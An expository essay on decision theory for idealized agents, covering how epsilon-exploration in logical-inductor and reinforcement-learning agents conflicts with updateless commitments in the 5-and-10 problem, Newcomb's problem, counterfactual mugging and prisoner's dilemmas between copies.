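# Epsilon-Exploration and Updateless Decision Making: Where Random Actions Conflict with Commitments

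## Random exploration and updateless choice: the background

An agent that uses epsilon-exploration has a small probability ε of taking a random action, or the action it least expects to take, regardless of which action it judges best. This is meant to let the agent learn what each of its options would lead to. According to updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent follows the policy it would have committed to before learning which situation it was in, where a policy is a function from possible observations to actions.

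Random exploration and updateless choice both figure in the study of idealized agents. Theorists describe these agents exactly, often in a few lines of code, to work out what a good decision is before anyone tries to approximate one in practice. Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which studies the subject because it wants advanced AI systems to be reliable. An idealized agent may know its own program, which creates a problem for the usual account of choice.

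### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It wants money, and nothing else is at stake. A natural rule is to compute, for each action, the expected utility given that the agent takes it, and then to take the action with the higher figure. For the larger note the figure is

```
E(U | A = 10)  =  sum over u of  u × P(U = u and A = 10) / P(A = 10)
```

where U is the agent's utility and A its action. Now suppose the agent has studied its own program and become certain that it takes the 5. Then P(A = 10) is zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the agent can hold any belief at all about what taking the 10 would bring. If it happens to believe "nothing", it takes the 5, and so bears out the certainty it started from. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that the gap is quite general. Given an accurate enough description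 of a deterministic agent, every action except the one it will take has probability zero.

Raising the probability slightly above zero avoids division by zero, but the belief may still be wrong, and an agent that never takes the 10 never sees the evidence against it. Soares and Fallenstein mention making the agent somewhat uncertain about its own action, but find this remedy unsatisfying. Their example is an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Given that it takes that action, it has been damaged and would pay a good deal for a reset, so the best action may look bad. A conditional expectation reflects whatever would cause the action, including causes unrelated to its merits, such as a random exploration step.

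### Logical inductors and the wealthy trader

The output of an agent's program is a mathematical fact, and standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the probability axioms require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, which no one can be before computing the digit.

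Their alternative is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it computes for longer. It works like a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price on day n, written P_n, is the probability the algorithm gives the sentence that day. A theorem prover settles more sentences every day. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can run in polynomial time, meaning reasonably fast. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

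Under that condition, prices must come to reflect any pattern that a fast program could spot, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting from it forever. Where there is no pattern to spot, as with very distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents until someone can compute the digit. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full paper by the same researchers, constructs an algorithm that meets the condition. It simulates an economy of traders and uses a fixed-point theorem to find, each day, prices at which they can gain almost nothing. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave it unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about "counterpossibilities", such as what would follow if a program returned something it does not return.

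The 5-and-10 problem is an example of this, and Scott Garrabrant analyzed it in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). His argument uses conditional bets. To bet on X given Y at odds q, a trader buys one share of "X and Y" and sells q shares of Y, where q is the price of "X and Y" divided by the price of Y. The sale then covers the cost of the purchase. If Y is false, the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If Y is true, the trader gains 1 − q if X is true and loses q if X is false.

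Take an agent that outputs 5 or 10 each day, receives a utility of one tenth of its output (0.5 or 1), and picks whichever action has the higher conditional expectation in the market. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets heavily enough every day to hold the expected utility of taking the 5 near 0.5 and that of taking the 10 near 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the 5 were accurate and its bets about the 10 are void, because the agent did not take it. It can therefore make the same bets the next day with its whole fortune, while better-informed traders are too poor to shift the price and cannot win its money. So there is a logical inductor with which this agent takes the 5 forever and earns half of what it could.

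Garrabrant's result shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it would be. When a reader asked whether one dominant trader was representative, the reply was that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyze, which pushes people towards studying worst cases. Another commenter pointed out that an inductor that gives probability 1 to everything already proved would handle this example, since the worth of each note is easy to prove. That seems right, but the agent can still fail on harder problems, where it can't find a proof and has to generalize from experience, because it has no experience of the action it never takes.

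### The exploration clause

The fix that Garrabrant considers is epsilon-exploration. On day n the agent runs this rule:

```
if P_n(A_n = 5)  < ε:   take 5
if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε:   take 10
if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10):   take 5
otherwise:   take 10
```

The agent carries out the first line that applies. The top two lines are the exploration clause, the part of the program that triggers exploration and overrides the usual choice. The bottom two are the agent as it was before. This version of the clause also goes by the name of the probabilistic chicken rule, or p-chicken, because the agent refuses any action it is more than 1 − ε sure it will take. (Agents that choose by searching for proofs have a similar "chicken rule", which makes them do otherwise if they can prove what they will do.)

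The clause removes the wealthy trader's protection. As long as the trader keeps the agent taking the 5, the price of "A_n = 10" falls, until it drops below ε. The clause then makes the agent take the 10, which gives a utility of 1, and this time the bets on the 10 count. The trader had been selling a contract for almost nothing that now pays out in full. Exploration keeps recurring, so the trader keeps losing, and its finite fortune cannot cover the losses. Other traders push the expected utility of the 10 up towards 1, and the agent eventually takes the 10 on all but a fraction ε of days. With ε at 1 percent, it averages a utility of about 0.995 a day, compared with 0.5 before.

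One commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested a milder fix, adding traders to keep the agent believing that it might take each action with probability at least ε, without its ever having to do so. The reply was that a conditional bet is void unless its condition comes true, so the rich trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the 10.

The agent must also be unable to see its explorations coming. If it explored on every hundredth day, a trader could simply stay out of the market on those days and go on distorting prices on the other ninety-nine. The usual way to prevent this is a sentence that refers to its own price:

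```
S_n is true exactly when P_n(S_n) < ε
```

The agent explores on day n if S_n is true. If the price of S_n were clearly below ε, S_n would be true and a share in it would be worth a dollar, so traders would buy and the price would rise. If the price were clearly above ε, S_n would be false and the share worthless, so traders would sell and the price would fall. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for sentences of this form, with any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the price converges to p. *Logical Induction* adds that the price ends up so close to p that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The frequency with which such sentences are true has p as a limit point, meaning that it keeps returning close to p but is not guaranteed to converge to it.

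Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with an example. A friend with a high-precision brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80 percent. Becoming confident in either answer makes that answer wrong. This pushes your probability towards 80 percent, where you can no longer tell whether the scanner will measure it as below 80 percent.

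With ε as the threshold, S_n comes true at a rate of about ε, and the agent, whose beliefs are the market's prices, can do no better than to expect exploration with probability ε each day. Garrabrant's four-line rule has the same structure. Once the agent prefers the 10, it takes the 5 exactly when the price of "A_n = 5" is below ε, so "A_n = 5" is self-referential in the same way as S_n. The agent cannot predict whether it will explore, but someone with enough computing power to calculate the price to many decimal places can.

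Agents that choose by a logical inductor's expected utilities and explore in this way go under the name of logical inductor decision theory (LIDT), and there are two main versions. When S_n is true, both can take whichever action they least expect of themselves given that they are exploring, which ensures that each action turns up at a rate of at least ε divided by the number of actions. On other days they differ in what they condition on:

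```
LIEDT takes the a that maximizes   E_n(U_n | A_n = a)
LICDT takes the a that maximizes   E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n)
```

The E stands for evidential and the C for causal, after the two best-known decision theories. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what an agent should expect on learning that it took the action, and causal decision theory judges it by what the action causes. LICDT treats its exploration steps like a randomized trial, on the idea that a random action should lack the correlations that ordinary choices have. Both versions feed their observations into the market before they choose.

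An agent might randomize for several different reasons. One is to learn, giving up something now to make better choices later. This makes sense only if later rounds resemble this one, and the agent must actually perform the exploratory action. Another is to keep conditional expectations well defined, which requires only a positive probability on each action. That applies even to a decision that will never recur, and the agent may never perform the unlikely action. A third is to hide the next move, as in rock-paper-scissors against an equally clever opponent. The payoffs in that game fix the probabilities at one third each, and the player gives up nothing by mixing, since every move does equally well against an opponent who mixes the same way. An exploring agent, by contrast, knowingly takes an action it thinks is worse. It also becomes hard to predict, though it has no opponent to hide from,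 and this can lower its payoff when others reward predictability.

### Choosing before the facts are in

The standard example of such a reward is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a version in which a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads, and pays it $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

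Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

```
0.5 × $100  −  0.5 × $10  =  $45
```

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss the comparison looks quite different. The agent standing in front of Omega loses $10 if it pays and nothing if it refuses, and the $100 lies in a branch that did not happen. An updateful agent, one that chooses by expected value after conditioning on everything it has learned, keeps its money. An updateless agent chooses by the expected value of a policy under its earlier beliefs, without first conditioning on the current observation, and pays. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the online forum where much of this theory first appeared, notes that causal and evidential decision theory both refuse Omega when the moment comes, although either would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

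Nesov's own amounts were $100 and $10,000, which give the policy of paying an expected value of $4,950. He noted that someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay. But in his problem, the agent first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign a contract, so whether it pays depends only on how it reasons.

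The $45 depends on the agent's earlier beliefs being sensible. A commenter on Nesov's post pressed this point with a second predictor, No-mega, who pays only those who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega's prize is also $100 and the agent initially expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth 45 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 100 × p, so the paying policy is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 percent. Defenders replied that an agent actually facing Omega has little reason to take No-mega seriously. That reply is in some tension with a theory that tells the agent to ignore what it has just observed, and it makes the choice of earlier beliefs a substantive part of the theory.

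Wei Dai first stated the theory, also in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai models the agent as a program S that receives an input X and returns an output. The world is a larger program, or several that the agent cares about, in which S runs. To choose, the agent compares what would happen across all of these programs for each output S could return on X. It never uses X to set the probability of any world to zero. Worlds drop out of the calculation only when nothing in them depends on what S does with X. In counterfactual mugging, the tails world stays in because Omega's prediction depends on what S would return on the input "heads", even though S never receives that input there.

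Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect for this to work. With $10 and $100 at stake, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than ten percentage points. To estimate that increase, the agent needs probabilities about what programs do. Dai simply assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply them, and logical inductors are the natural candidate for that part.

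Demski and colleagues write Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, as a rule for one observation at a time. Let o be the observation, A_o the actions available on seeing it, p the agent's prior beliefs, u its utility, and π* the policy it actually follows. An updateful rule is there for comparison:

```
updateful:   π*(o) = argmax over a in A_o of  E_p( u | o, π*(o) = a )
UDT 1.0:     π*(o) = argmax over a in A_o of  E_p( u | π*(o) = a )
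UDT 1.1:     π*    = argmax over all policies π of  E_p( u | π* = π )
```

The middle line is the top line without the o after the bar. UDT 1.1, which Dai proposed in 2010, also chooses all the responses together, to solve a coordination problem. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. UDT 1.0 makes each choice based on its beliefs about the other. If it assigns probability g to the other choice being green, then green is worth 10g and red is worth 5(1 − g), so it presses red whenever g is below a third. Two choices made this way can both settle on red and stay there. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies, finds them worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice.

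McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes UDT 1.1 as a calculation the agent can finish before any input arrives. The agent scores every mapping from inputs to outputs, keeps the best, and after that only looks up its answer. This can take a lot of computation, since two actions and twenty possible observations already give more than a million mappings. Demski and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a powerful agent to do all its thinking in advance, because any such agent will have to do some when a situation arises. They therefore see more promise in UDT 1.0.

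Soares and Fallenstein observe that a causal decision theorist who foresees a problem would pay to bind itself in advance, but if left unbound would do what it had wanted to rule out. Under either version of the updateless theory, an agent is meant to act as it would have bound itself to act, so it should gain nothing from the binding. Demski and colleagues prove a simple form of this for UDT 1.1. Every policy that involves rewriting one's own program has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, and if utility depends only on that behaviour, the rewriting policy can never do strictly better. The assumption is strong, but without something like it a world could penalize agents merely for being of a certain type.

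UDT's formulas still contain a conditional expectation for every response the agent will not give, so the 5-and-10 problem returns. The apparent remedy, exploration, makes the agent occasionally break its own policy at times it cannot foresee. This conflicts with updateless choice, because an updateless agent earns its $45 by having a policy of paying whenever Omega asks. Breaking the policy shows the agent only what follows an unplanned act in its current situation, while the value of a commitment can depend on what others predict, what the agent's copies do, or what happens in a branch it will never see.

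## Newcomb's problem: exploration measures the value of an unpredicted act

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, but one-boxers usually end up richer because the predictor is usually right.

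An agent with an exploration clause may take both boxes because it judges two-boxing best, or because the clause makes it do so at random when it judges one-boxing best. A predictor who understands how the agent judges will foresee the deliberate choice but may not foresee the random one. If it doesn't, the million is in the opaque box and the agent collects the contents of both boxes. The agent then has evidence of what two-boxing pays when the predictor doesn't expect it. Two-boxing as a regular practice pays far less, because the predictor then leaves the opaque box empty.

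### Why LIEDT takes both boxes

For LIEDT, which picks the action with the highest conditional expected utility in a logical inductor's market, the whole process can be worked out exactly. Let P be today's price for the sentence "the agent one-boxes today". The predictor, Omega, uses the same inductor as the agent and fills the opaque box with probability P. Let a full opaque box be worth 10, and count leaving the transparent box behind as a loss of 1. The agent's utility, averaged over whether Omega fills the box, is then

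```
U  =  10 × P − 1    if the agent one-boxes
U  =  10 × P        if the agent two-boxes
```

P is one of the inductor's own prices, so the traders can look it up. Exploration settles the bets on both actions, so the conditional expectations approach the true values, 10P − 1 for one-boxing and 10P for two-boxing. Two-boxing is worth 1 more whatever P is, so the agent ends up two-boxing whenever it does not explore.

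An agent that one-boxes with probability P earns 9P a day on average. With 1 percent exploration, the two-boxer's P falls to about 0.01, so it earns about 0.09 a day, whereas it would earn 9 by reliably one-boxing.

Starting the agent with a habit of one-boxing does not help. Suppose it one-boxes on 99 percent of days. An ordinary day then yields 8.9, and a day on which it explores by two-boxing yields 9.9. The inductor learns the difference, and the agent switches to two-boxing. As P falls towards 0.01, the payoff from two-boxing drops to 0.1 and the payoff from one-boxing to −0.9. The agent has now seen both high and low payoffs, but it attributes the change to P, which it takes as given each day. From every exploration it learns, correctly, that one-boxing would lower that day's payoff by 1.

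LIEDT two-boxes, although evidential decision theory is usually credited with one-boxing, on the grounds that one-boxing is evidence of a full box. LIEDT already knows P, so its action gives no further information about what Omega did. LICDT looks only at days of exploration and learns the same two values, so it two-boxes too.

Garrabrant's version of the problem uses the four-line agent that exploration cured of always taking the $5 note. Only the utility is different:

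```
U  =  ( A + 100 × P(A = 5) ) / 1000
```

The agent still gets the value of the note it takes, but it gets much more for being predicted to take the 5. Leaving out the division by 1000, an agent that reliably takes the 5 gets 105, and one that reliably takes the 10 gets 10. At any given price, taking the 10 yields 5 more, so exploration leads the agent to take the 10, as before. With ε at 1 percent, it averages 10.95, while taking the 5 on all but 1 percent of days would average 104.05. The wealthy trader from the original example would have accidentally increased the agent's payoff here.

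### A predictor that foresees the exploration too

Now suppose that Omega knows what the agent will actually do, including when it explores. The box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes, so one-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing yields 0. An agent that two-boxes while exploring finds the box empty. Exploration now measures the payoffs correctly, and both LIEDT and LICDT learn to one-box.

Omega need not be this good on every day. Suppose it knows the actual act on a fraction q of days, relies on P on the rest, and the agent can't tell which kind of day it is. Then

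```
E(U | one-box)  =  10 × (q + (1 − q) × P) − 1
E(U | two-box)  =  10 × (1 − q) × P
difference      =  10q − 1
```

The agent learns to one-box once q exceeds 10 percent. With Nozick's dollar amounts the threshold would be 0.1 percent. A policy of reliable one-boxing pays 9 for every value of q, including zero, so below the threshold the agent is giving up almost all of that because its explorations go unforeseen. The agent's pseudorandom exploration is predictable to anyone with enough computing power, which leads to the strange result that this agent does better against a stronger predictor. (When the agent is the stronger of the two, the problem goes by the name Agent Simulates Predictor, and it needs separate treatment.)

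### Reinforcement learners and ratifiable policies

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, found the same pattern without logical inductors, in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Their opening example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know the day's style and treat the car the same either way, so the trial may well favour careful driving. But once many self-driving cars drive carefully and people know it, other drivers cut them off and refuse them right of way. Careful driving then makes journeys longer than the trial suggested and loses some of its safety benefit.

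Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and action. Here they may also depend directly on the agent's policy, which in this setting gives each action a probability in each state. For Newcomb's problem there is one state, and if the policy one-boxes with probability p, the expected rewards are

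```
one-boxing:               10p
two-boxing:               10p + 5
the policy as a whole:    p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5)  =  5 + 5p
```

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing under every policy, but the policy's value rises with p, from 5 for always two-boxing to 10 for always one-boxing.

Value-based learners keep a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The main theorem applies to those whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges, and who in the limit take only the actions they rate highest. If the policy of such a learner converges, its limit must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the policy takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. If the limiting policy took an inferior action or left out a better one, the learner's estimates would eventually show it,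 because the learner keeps exploring. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, so a learner that explores forever cannot converge to the optimal policy.

The theorem is weaker without endless exploration, which shows how much of the trouble comes from exploring. A learner that stops trying some actions need only converge to a policy whose *chosen* actions are equally good, which Bell and colleagues call weak ratifiability. Every policy that always takes the same action in a given state meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner that starts with a low value estimate for two-boxing and never tries it will one-box forever and collect 10 a round. This is not a good reason to avoid exploration, since the same learner could also get stuck taking the $5 note.

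Even the weak condition excludes some optimal policies. In one of their examples, a policy loses heavily unless it mixes two actions almost evenly, although one action always yields exactly 1 more than the other. The best policy chooses the better action with probability 0.505, but no value-based learner of this kind can stay at that mix, because the two actions are not equally good.

Bell and colleagues note that in most statements of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the agent's *action* with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize in a way the predictor fails to anticipate. This corresponds to the case where the predictor foresees the exploration. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent it, and standard learners handle it well, which probably explains the common remark that any reinforcement learner will one-box because one-boxing gets the money. Bell and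 colleagues consider prediction of the *policy* more realistic for AI, since a program can act pseudorandomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

### Learners that never settle

Every process of this kind has a ratifiable policy if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may still fail to reach one. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, goes where he expects to find the traveller. Escaping gives a reward of 10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

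An ε-greedy learner, which takes its top-rated action with probability 1 − ε and explores otherwise, never chooses between the cities with equal probability, so it cannot converge. It may still spend half its days in each city over the long run, but this does not have the same effect as mixing evenly each day, because Death responds to that day's policy. With ε at 1 percent, the learner escapes on about 2 percent of days and averages 0.2.

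Softmax learners can mix actions because they give every action some probability, with more for higher estimates. They concentrate on the best action as a "temperature" parameter falls. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which being caught in Aleppo still yields 5. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which yields about 6.7. They lowered the temperature as n^(−α), where n counts the rounds, and ran 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each value of α tested, increasing to 510,000 trials per value between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a trial as a success if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5, since a learner stuck on always going there would value it at about 5. The learners converged reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough, with a kink in the success rate at α = 0.5.

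Slow cooling does not guarantee convergence. For a constructed three-action problem, Bell and colleagues prove that a broad class of softmax learners almost surely never converges, because learning moves any policy close to the only ratifiable one away from it. They suspect the same is true in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. Five softmax runs and five ε-greedy runs with ε at 1 percent support this. The ε-greedy learners kept switching between moves at longer and longer intervals.

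The best policy in that game is to pick any move and stick to it, which gives a draw every time and a payoff of 0. The ratifiable policy, which is to mix evenly, averages −3. But a learner that settles on rock will sometimes explore by playing paper while its opponent still plays rock, and win. Here too, exploration makes the unpredicted move look better than the usual one, even though the learner should stick with the usual one.

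### Experimenting with policies instead of acts

Later work on reinforcement learning mostly uses the word "performative" for environments that respond to the policy. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a *stable* policy, which is optimal in the environment it brings about, from an *optimal* one, which earns the most reward once the environment has responded. Stable here means essentially what ratifiable means above. Their method repeatedly finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, and lets the environment change. This converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a strong enough penalty term and the environment does not react too sharply.

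They show that a stable policy can be worse than the best available one, using an example with one state and two actions, a and b. When the agent plays a with probability θ, a pays 0.5 − kθ and b pays 0.5 + kθ, where k is a small constant. Always playing b is stable and earns 0.5 per round. Playing a with probability 1/4 earns 0.5 + k/8, or 0.525 when k is 0.2, because playing the inferior action more often raises the payoff of the other.

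Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy directly. Their algorithm shifts the whole policy slightly, measures what the shifted policies earn in the environments they produce, and moves in the direction of improvement. They prove that it reaches the optimum in polynomial time if the penalty term outweighs the environment's sensitivity to the policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, this method would detect the slope of 5 + 5p and move the learner towards one-boxing. This is still experimentation, but the predictor has to know about each change before the learner measures the result.

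*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds terms to a standard learning rule to account for how rewards and transitions shift with the policy. The paper credits Bell and colleagues with first proposing such a setting. Its guarantee is looser, ensuring only that the learner gets within roughly 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. If rewards are at most 1 a step, that gap is as large as the most that the best possible policy could earn in total. The paper's experiments, in which the method beat algorithms that seek stability, are therefore better evidence for it than the bound.

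Drawing policies at random partly remedies the failures to settle, but it doesn't help with Newcomb's problem. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) lets the learner draw its policy from a mixture at the start of each episode. Such mixtures can reach a *local* form of stability, in which no small change of policy looks profitable, however abruptly the environment responds. Stability against arbitrary changes can still be unattainable. The test for stability compares the mixture with alternatives inside the environments that the mixture has already produced, where two-boxing always looks better in Newcomb's problem. With the payoffs above, a mixture that one-boxes with average probability p falls short of stability by 5p, so only pure two-boxing is stable.

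An agent that already knows how the predictor works doesn't need to explore. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores whole policies and gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The transparent box held 1 and the opaque box held 10 or nothing. With accuracy α, always one-boxing earns 10α on average and always two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α exceeds 0.55, and the agent switched at that point. This shows that scoring policies gives the right answer when the agent knows the problem, but leaves open how an agent would learn that its policy matters, which exploration was meant to teach it.

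The agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does learn. It considers hypotheses that each consist of a recommended action and a promised reward, tests those whose promised reward is higher than it expects to get, and follows those that turn out to deliver the promised reward. The paper proves that this agent learns to one-box, provided that one-boxing pays a known amount whenever the agent does it, including when it is only testing a hypothesis. A predictor that foresees the tests satisfies this condition. Omega with its price P does not, because an agent that usually two-boxes and tries one-boxing once would almost certainly find the box empty.

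### Whether two-boxing is correct against an equal

One defence of LIEDT is that Omega knows no more about the agent than the agent knows about itself. Given P, the agent's choice has no effect on the opaque box and provides no new evidence about it, so causal and evidential reasoning agree that two-boxing is worth 1 more. On this view, the explorations measured the right thing, and the agent is just unlucky to face a predictor who rewards one-boxers.

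*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) offers this defence some support. It recommends two-boxing when the predictor sorts people into categories and is only moderately accurate. If the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, the paper recommends one-boxing even on causal grounds, because the agent may itself be the simulation whose choice determines whether the box is filled. Omega with its shared market fits neither description well, but it is, if anything, closer to the simulator. Facing an agent that one-boxes 99 percent of the time, it is right on 98 percent of days, which is more than rough sorting would achieve. It also reproduces the calculation that decides the agent's choice on ordinary days, and misses only the exploration.

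The defence is right about the best act for a given P, but it leaves out how P is set. The inductor's price tracks what the agent does, so an agent that holds P fixed while choosing is treating a consequence of its own rule as a fact about the world. A two-boxing rule earns almost nothing, while a one-boxing rule earns 9. This holds as long as Omega responds to the agent's habits, even if it is no better informed than the agent. In Aryal and colleagues' version, an accuracy just above 55 percent is enough. Likewise, other drivers know less about a self-driving car than its maker does, but a maker that used a secret trial to choose a driving style for the whole fleet would still get the journey times wrong.

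If Omega filled the box with a fixed probability, say the share of one-boxers in the general population, P would not depend on the agent's policy, and two-boxing would be the better rule as well as the better act. So the defence works only against predictors that don't learn the agent's habits. Some decision theorists would still reject this conclusion because they think rationality requires ratifiability, and Bell and colleagues note that the question is still disputed.

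The drawback of that requirement appears when agents are judged by *regret*, a common standard for learning algorithms that compares what an agent earned with what another action would have earned in the same circumstances. With P held fixed, the reliable one-boxer earns 9 every day with a regret of 1, while the reliable two-boxer earns nothing and has no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring agents to randomize to minimize regret, mainly because minimizing regret can mean minimizing the reward agents actually get. An updateless agent would avoid the loss by choosing its rule without conditioning on P, but it would need usable beliefs from before it knew P, which a logical inductor does not readily supply.

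## Coordination among copies that explore independently

Copies of an agent can coordinate without communicating because they run the same program and so make the same choice in the same situation. An agent that knows this can expect its copies to do whatever it does. But an agent gets direct evidence about the alternatives to its usual choice only by exploring, and if each copy explores at its own random times, the others usually don't match the action it tries.

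### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so standard game theory recommends defecting. But two copies of a deterministic program make the same choice, so they get either 3 each or 1 each. A program that will face its own copy therefore does better by cooperating.

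As a worked illustration, take two copies that normally cooperate, but with probability ε pick one of the two actions uniformly at random. Each copy then cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2. If they draw their random numbers separately, the average payoffs that each copy records are

```
defect:      5 × (1 − ε/2) + 1 × ε/2  =  5 − 2ε
cooperate:   3 × (1 − ε/2) + 0 × ε/2  =  3 − 1.5ε
```

With ε at 1 percent, each copy records an average payoff of 4.98 for defecting and 2.985 for cooperating, so both learn to defect. After that, they record 1 + 2ε for defecting and 1.5ε for cooperating, so they keep defecting. Their average payoff falls from about 3 to about 1. The records are accurate, since a single unexpected defection does earn almost 5. But a copy can't keep defecting while the other cooperates, because the other copy also learns to defect.

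Now suppose the copies share one exploration coin, which decides for both of them whether to explore and which action to take. When one copy explores by defecting, the other defects too, so the copies record a payoff of 1 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, whatever ε is. Copies that start out cooperating continue to do so, and copies that start out defecting learn to cooperate.

With these payoffs, sharing only the timing of exploration does not preserve cooperation. If the copies explore at the same moments but choose their actions separately, an explored defection meets cooperation half the time and averages 3. Cooperation averages slightly less than 3 because it sometimes meets an explored defection, so defection has a slightly higher average. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, defection would average 2.5, and cooperation would have the higher average for small ε.

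Exact copies of a LIDT agent would automatically explore together, because each explores when a certain price in its logical inductor is below ε, and copies that have computed for equally long and observed the same things have the same prices. But that price stays so close to ε that a trivial difference in what they have observed could put one copy's price above ε and the other's below it.

The same problem can arise when the opponent isn't a copy. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an LIEDT agent facing an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability P, its estimate of the chance that the agent will cooperate, and cannot foresee the agent's explorations. With the payoffs above, the agent's expected payoff is 1 + 4P from defecting and 3P from cooperating, so defecting is better by 1 + P. An agent that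 starts out cooperating finds its exploratory defections profitable and switches to defecting. The opponent then predicts defection more and more often, and the agent ends up with about 1 a round instead of 3. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent sees P fall but treats P as independent of its own choice.

### Two buttons and a hundred copies

Separate exploration can also keep copies in a bad habit. In the button problem from Demski and colleagues, a forgetful agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. As another worked illustration, suppose the agent habitually presses red, and on each press explores uniformly with probability ε. Whichever press it is making, the other one is green with probability ε/2, so the recorded values are

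```
green:   10 × ε/2        =  5ε
red:      5 × (1 − ε/2)  =  5 − 2.5ε
```

With ε at 1 percent, an agent that habitually presses red records an average of 5 cents for green and almost $5 for red, because both presses come up green only once in 40,000 attempts. Green looks better only if ε exceeds 2/3, because only then is the other press green more than a third of the time. An agent that habitually presses green records 10 − 5ε for green and 2.5ε for red, so exploration reinforces its habit too. With a shared coin, the agent would record $10 for green and $5 for red, but the coin's result would have to carry over from one press to the next despite the memory loss.

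Demski and colleagues note that UDT 1.0 would press green every time if the two occasions looked identical to the agent. It could then have only one response to both, and pressing green both times brings $10. Their version prevents this by telling the agent that it is choosing for the second time. But identical occasions would not help an agent that learns from separate explorations. It would have one policy for both presses, but when it explored green on one, it would usually still press red on the other, so it would still record 5ε for green.

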